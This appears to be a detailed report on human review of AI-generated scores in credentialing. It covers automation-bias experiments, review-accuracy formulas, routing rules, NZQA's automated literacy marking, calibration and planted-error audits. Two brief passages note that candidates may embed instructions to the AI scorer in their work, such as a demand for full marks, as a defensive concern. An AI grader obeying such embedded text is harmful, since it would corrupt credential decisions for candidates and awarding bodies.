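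These codebook labels had no agreed right answers, so the experiment shows how far the suggestions moved people's labels but not whether the labels got worse. Some may have improved. The workers were not trained assessors, and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4. Even so, the experiment shows how suggestions can inflate an automated scorer's measured accuracy. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47 when measured against labels from people who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 when the same output was measured against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed labels that were right with the share of right labels that the model found.) An awarding body that checks its AI by comparing pre-scores with reviewed scores will have the same problem, because the pre-scores have already influenced the reviewed scores.

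When a question has a right answer, wrong advice often leaves people worse off than no advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave 240 trainee teachers in China classroom scenarios. For each one, they chose a teaching plan and the reason for it, and an answer counted as right only if both matched the choice of an expert panel. Trainees who saw the AI's advice first were right 66% of the time when the advice was good and 37% when it was misleading. Given misleading advice, they copied both its plan and its reason 47% of the time, and their odds of being right were 42% lower than those of trainees who saw no AI advice.

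Trainees who committed to an answer before seeing the advice did better. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 10% of cases after misleading advice, and a wrong answer to a right one in 20% of cases after good advice. Half of the advice in the experiment was deliberately wrong and written to sound plausible, so these rates don't predict what would happen with a scorer that is usually right.

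Expertise seems to help only to a limited extent. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made tutoring decisions with and without AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more wrong decisions than people who didn't. When shown only an AI label, the tutors were wrong in 66% of these cases and the online workers in 76%.

Seeing an AI's explanation can make reviewers less likely to correct its mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compares the accuracy of raters who labelled items with several kinds of AI help and with none. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgements had about half the odds of choosing the right label that unassisted raters had. Raters who saw only its overall judgement also did slightly worse than unassisted raters, but that difference could be due to chance. Scoring products usually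 present a cited passage and a rationale to help reviewers check a score, but if these are persuasive, they may make a wrong score harder to reject than if reviewers saw the score alone.

Wrong AI suggestions don't always make people less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They took the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they weren't very good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Yet the help raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the AI got right and did not measurably lower it on questions the AI got wrong. People often got the latter questions wrong without help, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

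An older study of essay scoring is even more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) reports that experts marking difficult essays did better with feedback from a language model (QWK 0.77) than either the experts (0.71) or the automated scorer (0.73) did alone. But these figures don't show how many wrong AI scores the experts caught or how many right ones they made wrong.

### Numbers that are not scores, and approval that is not agreement

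An automated figure can influence marks even when it isn't a suggested mark. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026), 214 university teachers in China assessed the same course paper alongside a made-up AI detector report that put the likely AI content at either 7% or 87%. Teachers who saw the higher figure gave the paper lower marks overall and for originality, language and logical structure.

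Du and colleagues describe this partly as anchoring, but simple anchoring would have pulled marks up towards the high number. Here, the high number went with lower marks, so suspicion is the likelier explanation. Suspicion is partly reasonable for originality, since a teacher might think that a machine-written paper shows less independent thought. It is harder to defend for logical structure, which is the same whoever wrote the paper. No group marked without a report, so we can't tell whether the 87% lowered marks, the 7% raised them, or both. For awarding bodies, the practical worry is that a reviewer's screen may show other automated figures, such as a plagiarism percentage or a confidence rating, and that these may affect marks on unrelated criteria.

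Reviewers may also approve scores that they wouldn't have given. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people with business school grading experience marked answers to case studies themselves and then judged the AI's scores for the same work. Their scores and the AI's had a rank correlation of only 0.54. Yet they rated 96% of the AI's scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, and thought the AI's score was as good as their own or better in 74% of assignments.

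One possible reason is deference. Another is that open-ended work often has a range of defensible scores, and the graders were honestly reporting that the AI's score fell inside it. That might be good enough for comparing AI models, which was the purpose of the study, but it is less adequate when the defensible scores run from 13 to 15 and the cut score is 14. A reviewer who asks only whether a pre-score is reasonable could then approve either a pass or a fail.

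### When people waste or spoil good advice

Most of the evidence on the opposite failure comes from outside education. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists worked with and without an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged the diagnoses against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

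By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists moved their own estimates towards the AI's, and their diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI had not seen, did help.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. In the paper's model, people who make only the first mistake still do better with AI than without it, but the second mistake can leave them worse off.

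This double counting can happen in a portfolio review. Suppose a reviewer thinks there's a 70% chance that a candidate meets a criterion, and the AI also gives a 70% probability. If they used separate evidence and the odds were even to begin with, the two estimates together would justify about 84% confidence. If both were based on the same polished paragraph, confidence should stay at 70%.

That part of the study probably applies well to rubric scoring, because a reviewer and an AI scorer usually work from the same submission and may both overrate good prose. The benefit of clinical history applies less well. Assessors often work from an anonymous submission and have no information about the candidate that the AI lacks, though they may understand the workplace better or can watch a video that the AI couldn't process. The AI in the study was also an image classifier that gave probabilities,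 whereas most scoring products propose a definite number of points. A reviewer who sees only "3 out of 4" has even less information for deciding how much weight to give the score.

Doctors can also discount a result simply because it came from an AI. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection, followed by a test result. Some physicians read that the result came from an AI and others that it came from a dipstick, a familiar urine test. Although the two were equally accurate, physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it.

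The Greek experiment also varied the label, but its participants deferred more to the AI's harsh errors than to a colleague's. The results may differ because the Danish physicians were comparing an unfamiliar tool with one they had used for years. If so, assessors might discount a new scorer at first and later rely on it too much, and a trial in the first month would be a poor guide to how they treat it in the second year. Neither study followed people for long enough to test this.

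Evidence from hiring suggests that experts can make decisions worse when they overrule a test. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work but let managers overrule its recommendations. Managers who seemed to go against the test more often hired workers who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. This suggests that managers sometimes overruled the test without knowing anything it had missed.

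This finding applies only partly to credentialing. The managers were choosing among applicants, while an assessor applying a published rubric has less freedom to follow a hunch. How long someone stays in a job is also a rough measure of whether hiring them was a good decision. But firms find out when a new worker leaves, whereas an awarding body may never learn that it refused a competent candidate. Its assessors could therefore keep making bad exceptions for years without realizing it.

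*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest summary, pooling 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combinations also did better when people outperformed the AI than when the AI outperformed people.

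Scoring against a rubric is a decision task, so this average is discouraging for human review. But the experiments cover many kinds of work and AI systems that are now old, and beating the better of human or AI alone is a demanding test. An awarding body that must have a person decide could reasonably ask instead whether its assessors do better with pre-scores than without them, and the average result on that comparison favours AI help. The finding about relative skill is more useful here, because it implies that as automated scorers improve, reviewers will have to become more selective about when they overrule them.

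### Portfolio marking in thirteen minutes

None of these experiments used real credential submissions. The trial by Ersozlu and colleagues comes closest, since it used the teaching portfolios that final-year trainees in Australia must submit to show that they meet professional standards. Six assessors marked one portfolio without AI and then another with a GPT-4-based tool that found relevant passages, drafted feedback and suggested scores. The assessors were told to form a view of the portfolio before looking at the tool's output and to check its suggestions against the evidence.

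With the tool, average marking time fell from 79 minutes to about 13, and the fastest assessor took about eight. The assessors normally spend three to four hours on a submission. They said they saved time because they had less to write. Their feedback also covered more of the standards and cited evidence more often.

We can't tell from the trial whether the assessors also read less carefully. The two portfolios were different, everyone marked without AI first, and the reported results don't include how many wrong suggestions the assessors corrected or how many right ones they overruled. Thirteen minutes might be enough for an assessor who no longer has to draft comments, or it might be too short to read the portfolio properly.

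The assessors were aware of this risk, and several said they needed to slow down on borderline levels because a fluent draft could hide a weak link between the evidence and the judgement. Ersozlu and colleagues also compared the AI's feedback with the assessors' and found that the conclusions differed in 15% of the judgements they coded. Disagreement was more common where a judgement depended on context or on thin evidence. Reviewers have the most to contribute in these cases, but it is also hardest to show afterwards who was right.

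### Adding up corrections and new errors

For pass/fail decisions, one formula combines the two failures. Let *a* be the share of pre-scores that lead to the right decision, *c* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and *h* the share of right decisions that they spoil. Then:

$$\text{accuracy after review} = a + (1-a)c - ah$$

The first term is the accuracy of the pre-scores, the second adds the corrections and the third subtracts the new errors.

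In an example with invented numbers, the pre-scores are right for 900 of 1,000 candidates (*a* = 0.9), and reviewers correct half of the 100 wrong pre-scores (*c* = 0.5).

| | Reviewers spoil 3% of right decisions | Reviewers spoil 6% of right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | +50 | +50 |
| Right decisions spoiled | −27 | −54 |
| Right after review | 923 | 896 |

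Suppose the AI gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right, and reviewers correct half of its 100 mistakes. If they also wrongly change 3% of the right decisions, review adds 23 right decisions overall. If they wrongly change 6%, the programme ends up with four fewer right decisions than it would have without review.

Review breaks even when *h*, the share of right decisions that reviewers wrongly change, equals *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*, which is about 5.6% here. Above that limit, review introduces more errors than it corrects. The limit falls as the scorer improves. If reviewers still correct half of the wrong decisions, it is 2.6% when the pre-scores are 95% accurate and about 1% when they are 98% accurate.

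The formula also applies to a reviewer who ignores the pre-score and simply marks the work. If this reviewer reaches the right decision 85% of the time, whether or not the AI was right, then *c* is 0.85, *h* is 0.15, and accuracy after review is 85%, regardless of the AI's accuracy. A reviewer who approves everything has *c* and *h* of zero, which leaves accuracy at the AI's 90%. To do better than both, a reviewer has to change wrong decisions much more readily than right ones.

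A correction counts towards *c* only if it changes the decision. In the Greek experiment, teachers who saw a harsh AI score on work worth 8 gave final scores about 1.6 points from the fair score on average, or roughly 6.4 if none of them scored above 8. A 6.4 would pass the candidate if the cut score were 6, but if it were 7, the result would still be a false fail, even though the reviewer had raised the score by more than a point.

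The formula gives false passes and false fails equal weight, which few awarding bodies would accept for a credential such as one in giving medication. A body that awards such a credential should calculate *c* and *h* separately for candidates who meet the standard and those who don't, then weight each kind of error by its consequences.

No published study gives both *c* and *h* for the review of credential pre-scores, and a programme can't work them out from how often its reviewers change a decision. In the 3% example above, reviewers change 77 decisions in 1,000, making 50 corrections and 27 new errors. Reviewers who made 20 corrections and 57 new errors would also change 77 decisions, but accuracy would fall to 86.3%. To tell these two groups apart, the programme needs submissions whose right decision it already knows, including plenty that the AI scored correctly.

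## Which scores should a person review, and should the reviewer see the AI's score first?

Sending every pre-score to a reviewer isn't automatically the safest choice, because a reviewer can change a right decision to a wrong one as well as correct a wrong one. Routing is the rule for choosing which pre-scores a person checks. A programme can send all of them, those near the cut score, those with low confidence, a random sample, or a combination of these.

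### What each kind of routing misses

| Pre-scores that go to a reviewer | What this finds best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | Errors anywhere on the scale | Errors that reviewers approve |
| Those near the cut score | Small errors that change the result | Large errors that put a score far from the cut |
| Those with low confidence | Odd or ambiguous submissions | Confident mistakes |
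| A random sample | The overall error rate | Most individual errors |

Reviewing every AI score gives each candidate a human check, but it also gives reviewers the most chances to change correct scores to wrong ones. Long runs of correct scores may encourage reviewers to approve scores without checking them carefully.

When the cut score is 14 out of 20, a one-point error matters at 14 but hardly at all at 19. Reviewing scores in a band around the cut therefore focuses effort where small errors change results. But the AI's own score determines who falls inside the band. If a trainee care manager's video uploads without sound, the AI might give 7 to work that deserves 16. A 7 would fall outside any sensible band, so nobody would review it. Compression, where the AI pulls scores toward the middle of the scale, can exclude many candidates at once. In the OpRaise experiment, AI marks were almost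 twelve points too low on average for work that university staff had put at 70 or above. With a cut score of 70, a band of three points either side would leave out many of those candidates.

Low-confidence routing can flag a submission like the silent video for review if the system detects that something is missing. It will miss a fluent, well-organised portfolio that the AI overrates with high confidence.

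A random 5% sample finds only about 5% of the wrong decisions. Its main use is to estimate how many errors the other methods miss, so a programme should draw it from the pre-scores that nobody would otherwise check. If careful markers review 500 of these and find no wrong decisions, the true rate is very likely below 0.6%. (With no errors found, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about three divided by the sample size.) A body that certifies 300 people a year would have to pool several years of candidates to get that precision.

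### The New Zealand literacy writing test

The best-documented case of routing scores to human reviewers comes from the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA). Students usually take its literacy writing assessment, standard 32405, in Year 10. The result is more like a credential than an essay mark is, because it is either achieved or not achieved and counts towards the national school qualification. Each student writes two pieces, and markers score each piece from 0 to 4 on accuracy, content, language and structure.

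In a March 2025 email released in NZQA's *AI Marking and Assessment*, chief executive Grant Klinkum estimated how much human re-marking would raise the agreement rate between automated and human marking. The two had agreed about 80% of the time in a pilot with about 35,000 responses. For an expected 50,000 students, he estimated that re-marking the 5,000 responses closest to the boundary would raise the rate to a theoretical 83%, and re-marking 20,000 would raise it to 93%.

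That projection counts every re-marked response as an agreement, since the human mark replaces the automated one. The remaining 7% is about 3,500 students whose work no marker would see, though a marker would have disputed the automated result. Some of those automated results would be right, because human markers err too. Klinkum's figures for agreement between human markers in other New Zealand assessments ranged from 75% to 87%.

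For the May 2025 assessment, NZQA contracted 43 experienced markers, who marked 20,128 responses without seeing the automated scores. That total equals over 36% of the number of students who took part. "Response" here seems to mean a student's pair of pieces, since researchers later analysed 37,469 separate human-marked pieces from this event. The markers re-marked work at the boundary or within 1.5 score points of it, according to NZQA's *Official Information Act Request* (2025). They also marked all work flagged as low-confidence. If only one of a student's pieces qualified, they marked both.

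The human mark prevailed wherever the human and machine marks differed. NZQA had set this rule beforehand in *Shortened timeframes for NCEA co requisite results release* (2025). The plan allowed about four weeks after the assessment for human checking, although the machine marks would be ready very quickly. Students still got their results 3.5 weeks earlier than the year before, Klinkum reports in *Embracing AI in student assessments* (2025). He had written in his March email that there would be no cost savings in the short to medium term.

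### Which model marked which event

NZQA has used two scoring models, and its documents don't always make clear which one they mean.

| Event | Model that produced the live scores | Use of NZQA's own model |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A vendor's commercial model | Quality assurance and evaluation |
| September 2025 | A vendor's commercial model | Quality assurance |
| May 2026 | NZQA's own model | Live scoring |

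Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026) state most clearly that the commercial model did the live scoring at both 2025 events. The New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER) published their report, *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, in February 2026. ClearPoint, a technology firm that NZQA hired, confirms in its *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026) that NZQA's own model first ran live at the first event of 2026.

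Other documents make this less clear. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026) places a pilot of NZQA's model in May 2025, while NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* dates its trial to September 2025. NZCER's second review, from August 2026, refers to the model's performance across "three live assessment events", although according to a footnote, the model did not do the operational marking in September 2025.

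For May 2025, NZQA reported that automated and human scores matched exactly on 64.9% of criterion scores. That figure almost certainly belongs to the vendor's model, because Dong and colleagues found 79.7% for NZQA's own model on the same event, after merging scores of 0 and 1. The corresponding figure for May 2026 is 79.6%. Most of the difference between the published 64.9% and 79.6% therefore probably comes from the switch between models rather than from a large improvement in one model.

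### How NZQA chose scripts in May 2026

By the time of the 2026 event, NZQA had a more deliberate routing plan. Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, the August review, describe three groups of scripts that went to human markers:

- about 5,500 scripts with a flag for low confidence or a safety concern, which was every such script and about 10% of the total
- up to 1,000 scripts that the model had scored 1 or 4, the rarer ends of the scale
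- about 10,000 scripts near the expected cut score

Together these made up about 16,500 scripts, or 30% of the total. The markers again worked blind. On individual criteria, the automated score matched the human score exactly 79.6% of the time and came within one point 99.8% of the time. Totals for each piece, out of 16, matched exactly in 40.1% of cases and came within one point in 84.5%. The automated totals were 0.29 points lower on average.

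NZQA chose the checked scripts because they looked doubtful, extreme or close to the boundary, so they were not a representative sample. Dong and Darr warn against treating these figures as estimates for all responses. It's hard to say which way the selection biases the figures. Flagged scripts are probably harder to score than most, which would lower agreement. But if the model gave a weak script a comfortable pass with high confidence, the script would usually go unchecked, so the figures would leave out some of the most serious errors. The selection method was also different in September 2025, when the vendor's scores determined which scripts people marked, so even the comparison between that event and May 2026 is unreliable.

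The same caution applies to the results for different groups of students. The gaps between groups were nearly the same in automated and human marks. The largest difference, 0.055 points on the 0–4 scale, was in the gap between schools whose students face fewer socio-economic barriers and schools whose students face more. The automated marks widened this gap only slightly, but they did so on all four writing tasks.

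Dong and Darr advise NZQA to add a random sample of about 500 to 1,000 scripts, and perhaps to have two people mark each one. This would address the plan's biggest weakness, which is that about 38,500 scripts went unchecked in May 2026. If 1% of those scripts had the wrong result, 385 students would be affected, and a random sample of 1,000 of the unchecked scripts would include about ten of the errors.

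Their advice on the boundary group is more debatable. Given the high agreement, they suggest that NZQA could make the group smaller, or let its markers review the automated scores instead of marking blind. But their agreement figures pool all three groups, and they don't count how often a human mark changed a result from achieved to not achieved or back, which even a one-point difference can do near the boundary. NZQA could use marks it already holds to count the changed results at each distance from the cut score, then narrow the band to the point where changes become rare.

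Some errors would escape review whichever band of scores people check. Dong and colleagues traced six very large disagreements from May 2025 to essays that had lost part of their text before NZQA's model scored them. People marked these essays because the vendor's model had put them near the boundary. If NZQA's own model had been live, the shortened essays might have scored too low for anyone to check, although NZQA says its newer safeguards will catch such cases. ClearPoint also found that NZQA rebuilt each response from snapshots taken every 30 seconds to five minutes, and that nothing showed which snapshot was final. Any error in the rebuilt text would also be in the version a human marker reads.

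### What a model's confidence means

A "low confidence" flag can reflect features of the response, such as its length or relevance, rather than the chance that its score is wrong. In May 2025, NZQA gave repetitive or very short responses as examples of what triggered the flag. In 2026, according to Dong and Darr, the flag came from a separate large language model that checked for off-topic writing. ClearPoint identifies that model as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and describes two checks, one for relevance and one for harmful intent. An on-topic essay could therefore pass both checks even if its score were badly wrong.

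ClearPoint reports 100% precision in detecting off-topic responses in a test of 1,000 samples, so every response flagged as off-topic was off-topic. Precision doesn't measure how many off-topic responses the check missed. Dong and Darr also point out that students might manipulate the flag by writing instructions to the language model in their essays, and they recommend extending the check to copied prompts and marking criteria.

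Other scoring systems do produce a measure of confidence. A model trained to assign levels may give a probability for each one, such as 70% for level 3 and 25% for level 2. A programme can ask a general-purpose language model to state its confidence, or have it score the same work several times and measure how often the results agree. These confidence figures are calibrated if they match the observed accuracy, so that 90% of the scores with 90% confidence are correct.

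There is good reason to expect an AI's confidence in its scores to differ from its accuracy. A probability learned from one set of candidates may not hold for the next, and a language model's stated confidence is generated text like the rest of its output. Repeated runs can agree and still be wrong every time, as in AlGhamdi's Saudi exam study.

Confidence in a criterion score is also different from confidence in the credential decision. If an AI is 90% likely to be right on each of five criteria, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five scores are right is only 59%. The decision may still be correct, because a candidate who scored 19 out of 20 would pass even if two scores were a point too high.

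To test calibration, a programme can take a random set of submissions, have people mark them blind, and group the AI's decisions by stated confidence. Ideally several people mark each submission, so that one marker's mistake doesn't count against the AI. Here is an invented result for 1,000 submissions:

| Stated chance that the decision is right | Submissions | Right decisions | Observed error rate |
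|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 558 | 7% |
| 80% to 94% | 300 | 261 | 13% |
| Below 80% | 100 | 70 | 30% |

The AI is overconfident about the top group, whose error rate should be 5% at most. Its confidence ranking is still somewhat useful, because the least confident 10% of submissions contain 30 of the 111 wrong decisions (27%), compared with about 11 in a random 10%. But a programme that reviewed only that group would miss the other 81. The simplest fix is to replace the stated confidence with the observed error rate for each group, and to measure that rate again whenever the model, the rubric or the type of task changes.

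### A rule for deciding what to review

A credentialing program can use an observed error rate to calculate whether a review is worthwhile. Let *r* be the chance that the AI's decision on a submission is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, and *k* the cost of a review. As in the earlier formula for accuracy after review, *c* is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and *h* is the share of right decisions that they wrongly change.

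Without review, the expected loss is *rL*. With review, it is *r*(1 − *c*)*L* from errors that remain, plus (1 − *r*)*hL* from new errors, plus *k*. Review is worthwhile when it lowers the total, which happens when:

$$rcL - (1-r)hL > k$$

Solving for *r* gives the threshold:

$$r > \frac{k/L + h}{c + h}$$

In an invented example, suppose reviewers correct half of the wrong decisions (*c* = 0.5) and wrongly change 3% of the right ones (*h* = 0.03). If a wrong decision costs 500 and a review costs 10, the threshold is (0.02 + 0.03)/0.53, or about 9.4%. The programme would then review the two less confident groups in the calibration table above and check the most confident group only at random. The formula assigns the same cost to a false pass and a false fail.

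The same threshold can set the width of a band around the cut score. For example, the trainee care manager's rubric has a cut score of 14 out of 20, and we assume here that the AI's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Pre-score | Chance that the decision is wrong | Review at a 9.4% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or 14 | 37% | Yes |
| 12 or 15 | 16% | Yes |
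| 11 or 16 | 5% | No |
| 10 or 17 | 1% | No |

The trainee's pre-score was 15, so a reviewer would see it and could find the colleague's plan. A real scorer also makes occasional gross errors that a bell curve doesn't predict, such as the zeros Lin's models gave to some official answers. The real risk at 10 or 17 is therefore probably higher than the table shows.

If a wrong decision costs 5,000 instead of 500, the threshold falls only from 9.4% to 6.0%, because each correct decision that a reviewer makes wrong also costs ten times as much. Even if review were free, the threshold would be 5.7%. To justify reviewing more cases, a programme has to get reviewers to make fewer correct decisions wrong.

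That conclusion assumes *h* is the same at every score, which is unlikely. At a score of 14, lowering one criterion by a point turns a pass into a fail. At 19, a reviewer would have to take off six points to do the same, so *h* is close to zero and the threshold drops to 4%. A programme should estimate *c* and *h* separately for borderline and clear cases if it has enough data.

Assigning different costs to the two errors can change the rule drastically. For a credential in giving medication, suppose a false pass costs 5,000 and a false fail 500, with everything else unchanged. Reviewing a pass is then worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds about 1%, but reviewing a fail is worthwhile only above 40%, because the reviewer might wrongly pass someone dangerous. Few awarding bodies would want to leave nearly all fails unchecked, which suggests that 500 is too low a cost for a false fail.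 Where every submission must have a human assessor anyway, as at Digital Promise, the awarding body can use the same calculation to decide which submissions get a second assessor.

### Blind marking, judging first or seeing the score at once

Once a submission goes to a reviewer, the programme has to decide when to show the pre-score.

| When the reviewer sees the pre-score | Independence | Cost | What the programme learns |
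|---|---|---|---|
| Never (blind marking) | Full | A complete marking, and a way to settle differences | How often a person and the AI really agree |
| After recording a judgement | Full for the first score, partial for the final one | A complete marking and a second look | Real agreement, and how the pre-score changes minds |
| At once | Little | Usually the lowest | Only whether the reviewer changed the score |

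The experiments favour having reviewers score the work before they see the AI's score. In the codebook study by Schroeder and colleagues, seeing GPT-4's suggestions roughly doubled how often people's labels matched those suggestions, and the trainee teachers in Yan's experiment did better if they had committed to an answer first. Scoring first therefore offers some protection against the AI's influence, and reviewers can still use its score to spot something they overlooked. This works only if the software locks the reviewer's score before showing the AI's. Reviewers may also put less effort into their own score if they know they will see the AI's afterwards. A programme could check for this by comparing their scores with those of reviewers who never see the AI's score.

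Seeing the AI's score first should save reviewers time, as the AI tool did in the Australian portfolio trial, but this isn't guaranteed. The codebook workers took longer with suggestions than without them.

When a blind human mark automatically overrides the AI's score, as it did in New Zealand in 2025, the marker's mistakes can replace correct pre-scores. For a blind marker who is right 85% of the time, *c* is 0.85 and *h* is 0.15, so with the same invented costs as before, the review threshold rises to 17%. A single blind mark is therefore a good replacement for a doubtful pre-score, but not for one that is very probably right.

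This complicates Dong and Darr's suggestion that boundary markers could review the automated scores instead of marking blind. Markers who see an accurate score might overturn fewer correct decisions. But at the boundary, a one-point shift towards the automated score can change the result, and the Greek teachers left much of a three-point error uncorrected. NZQA also retrains its model on the human marks. If those marks moved towards the model's scores, the next version would be trained partly on the previous version's output, and the agreement figures would rise whether or not the scoring had improved.

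A programme could instead show reviewers the pre-score for most boundary submissions and hide it for a few hundred chosen at random. Comparing the two groups would show how much seeing the pre-score changes reviewers' decisions, and the programme could still use the blind marks to check and retrain the model.

### Planted wrong scores

Blind marks show how good the AI is, but a programme also needs to know whether its reviewers notice when the AI is wrong. It can test this by planting wrong pre-scores among the real ones. The programme takes past submissions for which several experts have agreed on the right result, changes each pre-score so that it gives the wrong result, and puts the submissions in the reviewers' queue. The share of these pre-scores that reviewers correct estimates *c*. The programme should also include past submissions with correct pre-scores to estimate *h*, because otherwise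 a reviewer who overruled everything would appear perfect.

Errors planted to test reviewers should resemble the AI scorer's real ones. For example, a planted error could raise the score for "plans for risk" from 1 to 3 and cite a fluent passage about somebody else's plan. This is a better test than an absurd score, such as zero for excellent work, which tests only whether the reviewer is paying attention at all. The set should include scores that are too harsh, scores that are too lenient, and some submissions with missing evidence. Planted errors should also be rare, because reviewers who see one in every five submissions will be more alert than usual.

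One reviewer's results are imprecise when they come from few cases. A reviewer who corrects 12 of 20 planted errors has a correction rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. Estimating *h*, the rate at which reviewers wrongly change correct decisions, takes even more cases. If reviewers wrongly change 9 of 300 correct decisions, the rate is 3%, with an interval from about 1.4% to 5.6%. Across that interval, the review threshold in the worked example ranges from about 7% to 14%. Most programmes will have to pool results across reviewers and use individual results only to decide who needs a closer look.

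Reviewers should know that planted cases exist, but not which ones they are. The programme must also ensure that a planted score can never reach a real candidate's record, which is the main reason to use closed cases with identifying details removed. If reviewers recognise an old submission, the test no longer measures their attention, so the programme should regularly replace the planted cases.

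## When should a reviewer accept, adjust or reject a score?

Planted errors can show whether reviewers change the right scores, but reviewers first need to know what justifies a change. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, covers a similar decision in its *GCE Qualification Level Guidance* for exam boards. Someone reviewing an A-level script may change the original mark only to correct a "Marking Error", meaning a mark that nobody could reasonably have given in light of the student's answer, the marking criteria and the board's procedures. If two trained markers could each defend a different mark, the original stands.

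Those rules protect marks given by trained people, and they apply after someone has asked for a review. An AI pre-score doesn't come from a trained assessor, and the reviewer usually sees it before any result exists. An awarding body can still use Ofqual's distinction between an error and a difference of opinion, but it has less reason to protect a pre-score when a difference of opinion determines whether the candidate gets the credential.

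### Five steps to a decision

1. Confirm that the work is complete, and that the AI scored the right files against the rubric version that applied to this candidate. In one of its performance assessments for certification, ETS gives a step zero if required documents are missing or illegible. That is reasonable if the candidate left them out, but if the upload lost the sound from a video, a zero would punish the candidate for a technical fault. edTPA, a US assessment for trainee teachers, shows a code in place of a score when a submission can't be scored, so nobody mistakes the problem for weak work.

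2. Find the evidence for each criterion in the work itself before relying on the passages that the AI cites. Then check that each cited passage is the candidate's own and is relevant to that criterion.

3. Compare the evidence with the description of the proposed level and with the levels directly above and below it. Ofqual has reviewers separate tasks that have a right answer from tasks that call for judgement. If the task calls for judgement, the question is whether a trained assessor could defend the proposed level.

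4. Add up the scores and apply every pass rule, including any minimum for a single criterion. Leaving this until the levels are settled makes it harder for a hoped-for result to influence them.

5. Accept, adjust or reject the pre-score.

### The test for each outcome

A reviewer should accept a pre-score if they can point to evidence that supports every level in it, even if they would not have chosen exactly the same levels. Ofqual warns people who decide appeals not to accept an expert's report uncritically, because that would leave the decision to the expert. Similarly, a reviewer who approves a pre-score because it looks about right leaves the decision to the AI.

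A reviewer should adjust a pre-score when a criterion score is wrong but the rest is sound. Ofqual's examples of unreasonable judgement apply well here. They include scoring far more strictly or leniently than a trained assessor would, and withholding credit that any competent assessor would have given. Reviewers have to correct scores that are too high as well as those that are too low, because correcting only the errors that hurt candidates will let false passes through. In England's school exams, according to *Review of marking for GCSE AS and A level results*, a correction can lower a mark as well as raise it.

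Rejection is for faults that undermine the whole score, even if the total looks plausible:

- The AI scored the wrong input or couldn't read it properly. It may have received another candidate's file or a scan with missing pages.
- The work contains text aimed at the scorer, such as an instruction to award full marks. The reviewer can't tell which criteria it affected.
- The awarding body hasn't validated the AI for this task. Williamson concludes that the evidence has to be specific to the qualification, including its candidates, the skills it measures and its types of task. Even a model that has had extra training for one task may get worse at another, as Casabianca and colleagues point out.
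- Several criterion scores are wrong.

The number of wrong scores that justifies rejecting the whole set needs to be fixed in advance. Suppose an AI gets each of four criteria wrong 10% of the time, and the errors are independent. About 5% of submissions would then have two or more errors by chance. But two errors could also share a cause, such as a misread task, that affects the remaining scores less visibly. For a rubric with four criteria, two wrong scores seem a sensible trigger for rejection, though each rejection requires a full marking.

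Some scoring faults are visible only when someone compares candidates' answers. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, propose a workflow in which a second AI agent compares answers in small random groups and flags similar reasoning that received different scores. An instructor can then approve, revise or reject each score. They tested the scoring but not the comparison step, so we don't know how many faults it would find.

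### A worked example

In a hypothetical credential for workplace trainers, a candidate submits a session plan, a video and a written reflection. The rubric has four criteria, each scored from 0 to 4. To pass, a candidate needs a total of at least 10 and no criterion below 2. The AI proposes 3 for planning, 3 for explaining, 2 for checking understanding and 2 for adapting to learners. These scores total 10, which would be just enough to pass.

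The rubric describes the levels for checking understanding as follows:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 | Does not check |
| 1 | Asks only whether learners understand |
| 2 | Has learners answer a question or do a task that tests their understanding |
| 3 | Does this at several points and corrects mistakes |
| 4 | Also changes the session in response to those mistakes |

The review could end in several ways, depending on what the reviewer finds.

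| What the reviewer finds | Action | Scores | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work supports all four levels | Accept | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 10 | Pass |
| The evidence for checking understanding is text copied from the brief | Adjust | 3, 3, 1, 2 | 9 | Fail |
| The AI missed a demonstration that meets level 4 for explaining | Adjust | 3, 4, 2, 2 | 11 | Pass |
| The AI scored another candidate's video | Reject | None | None | Fresh marking |

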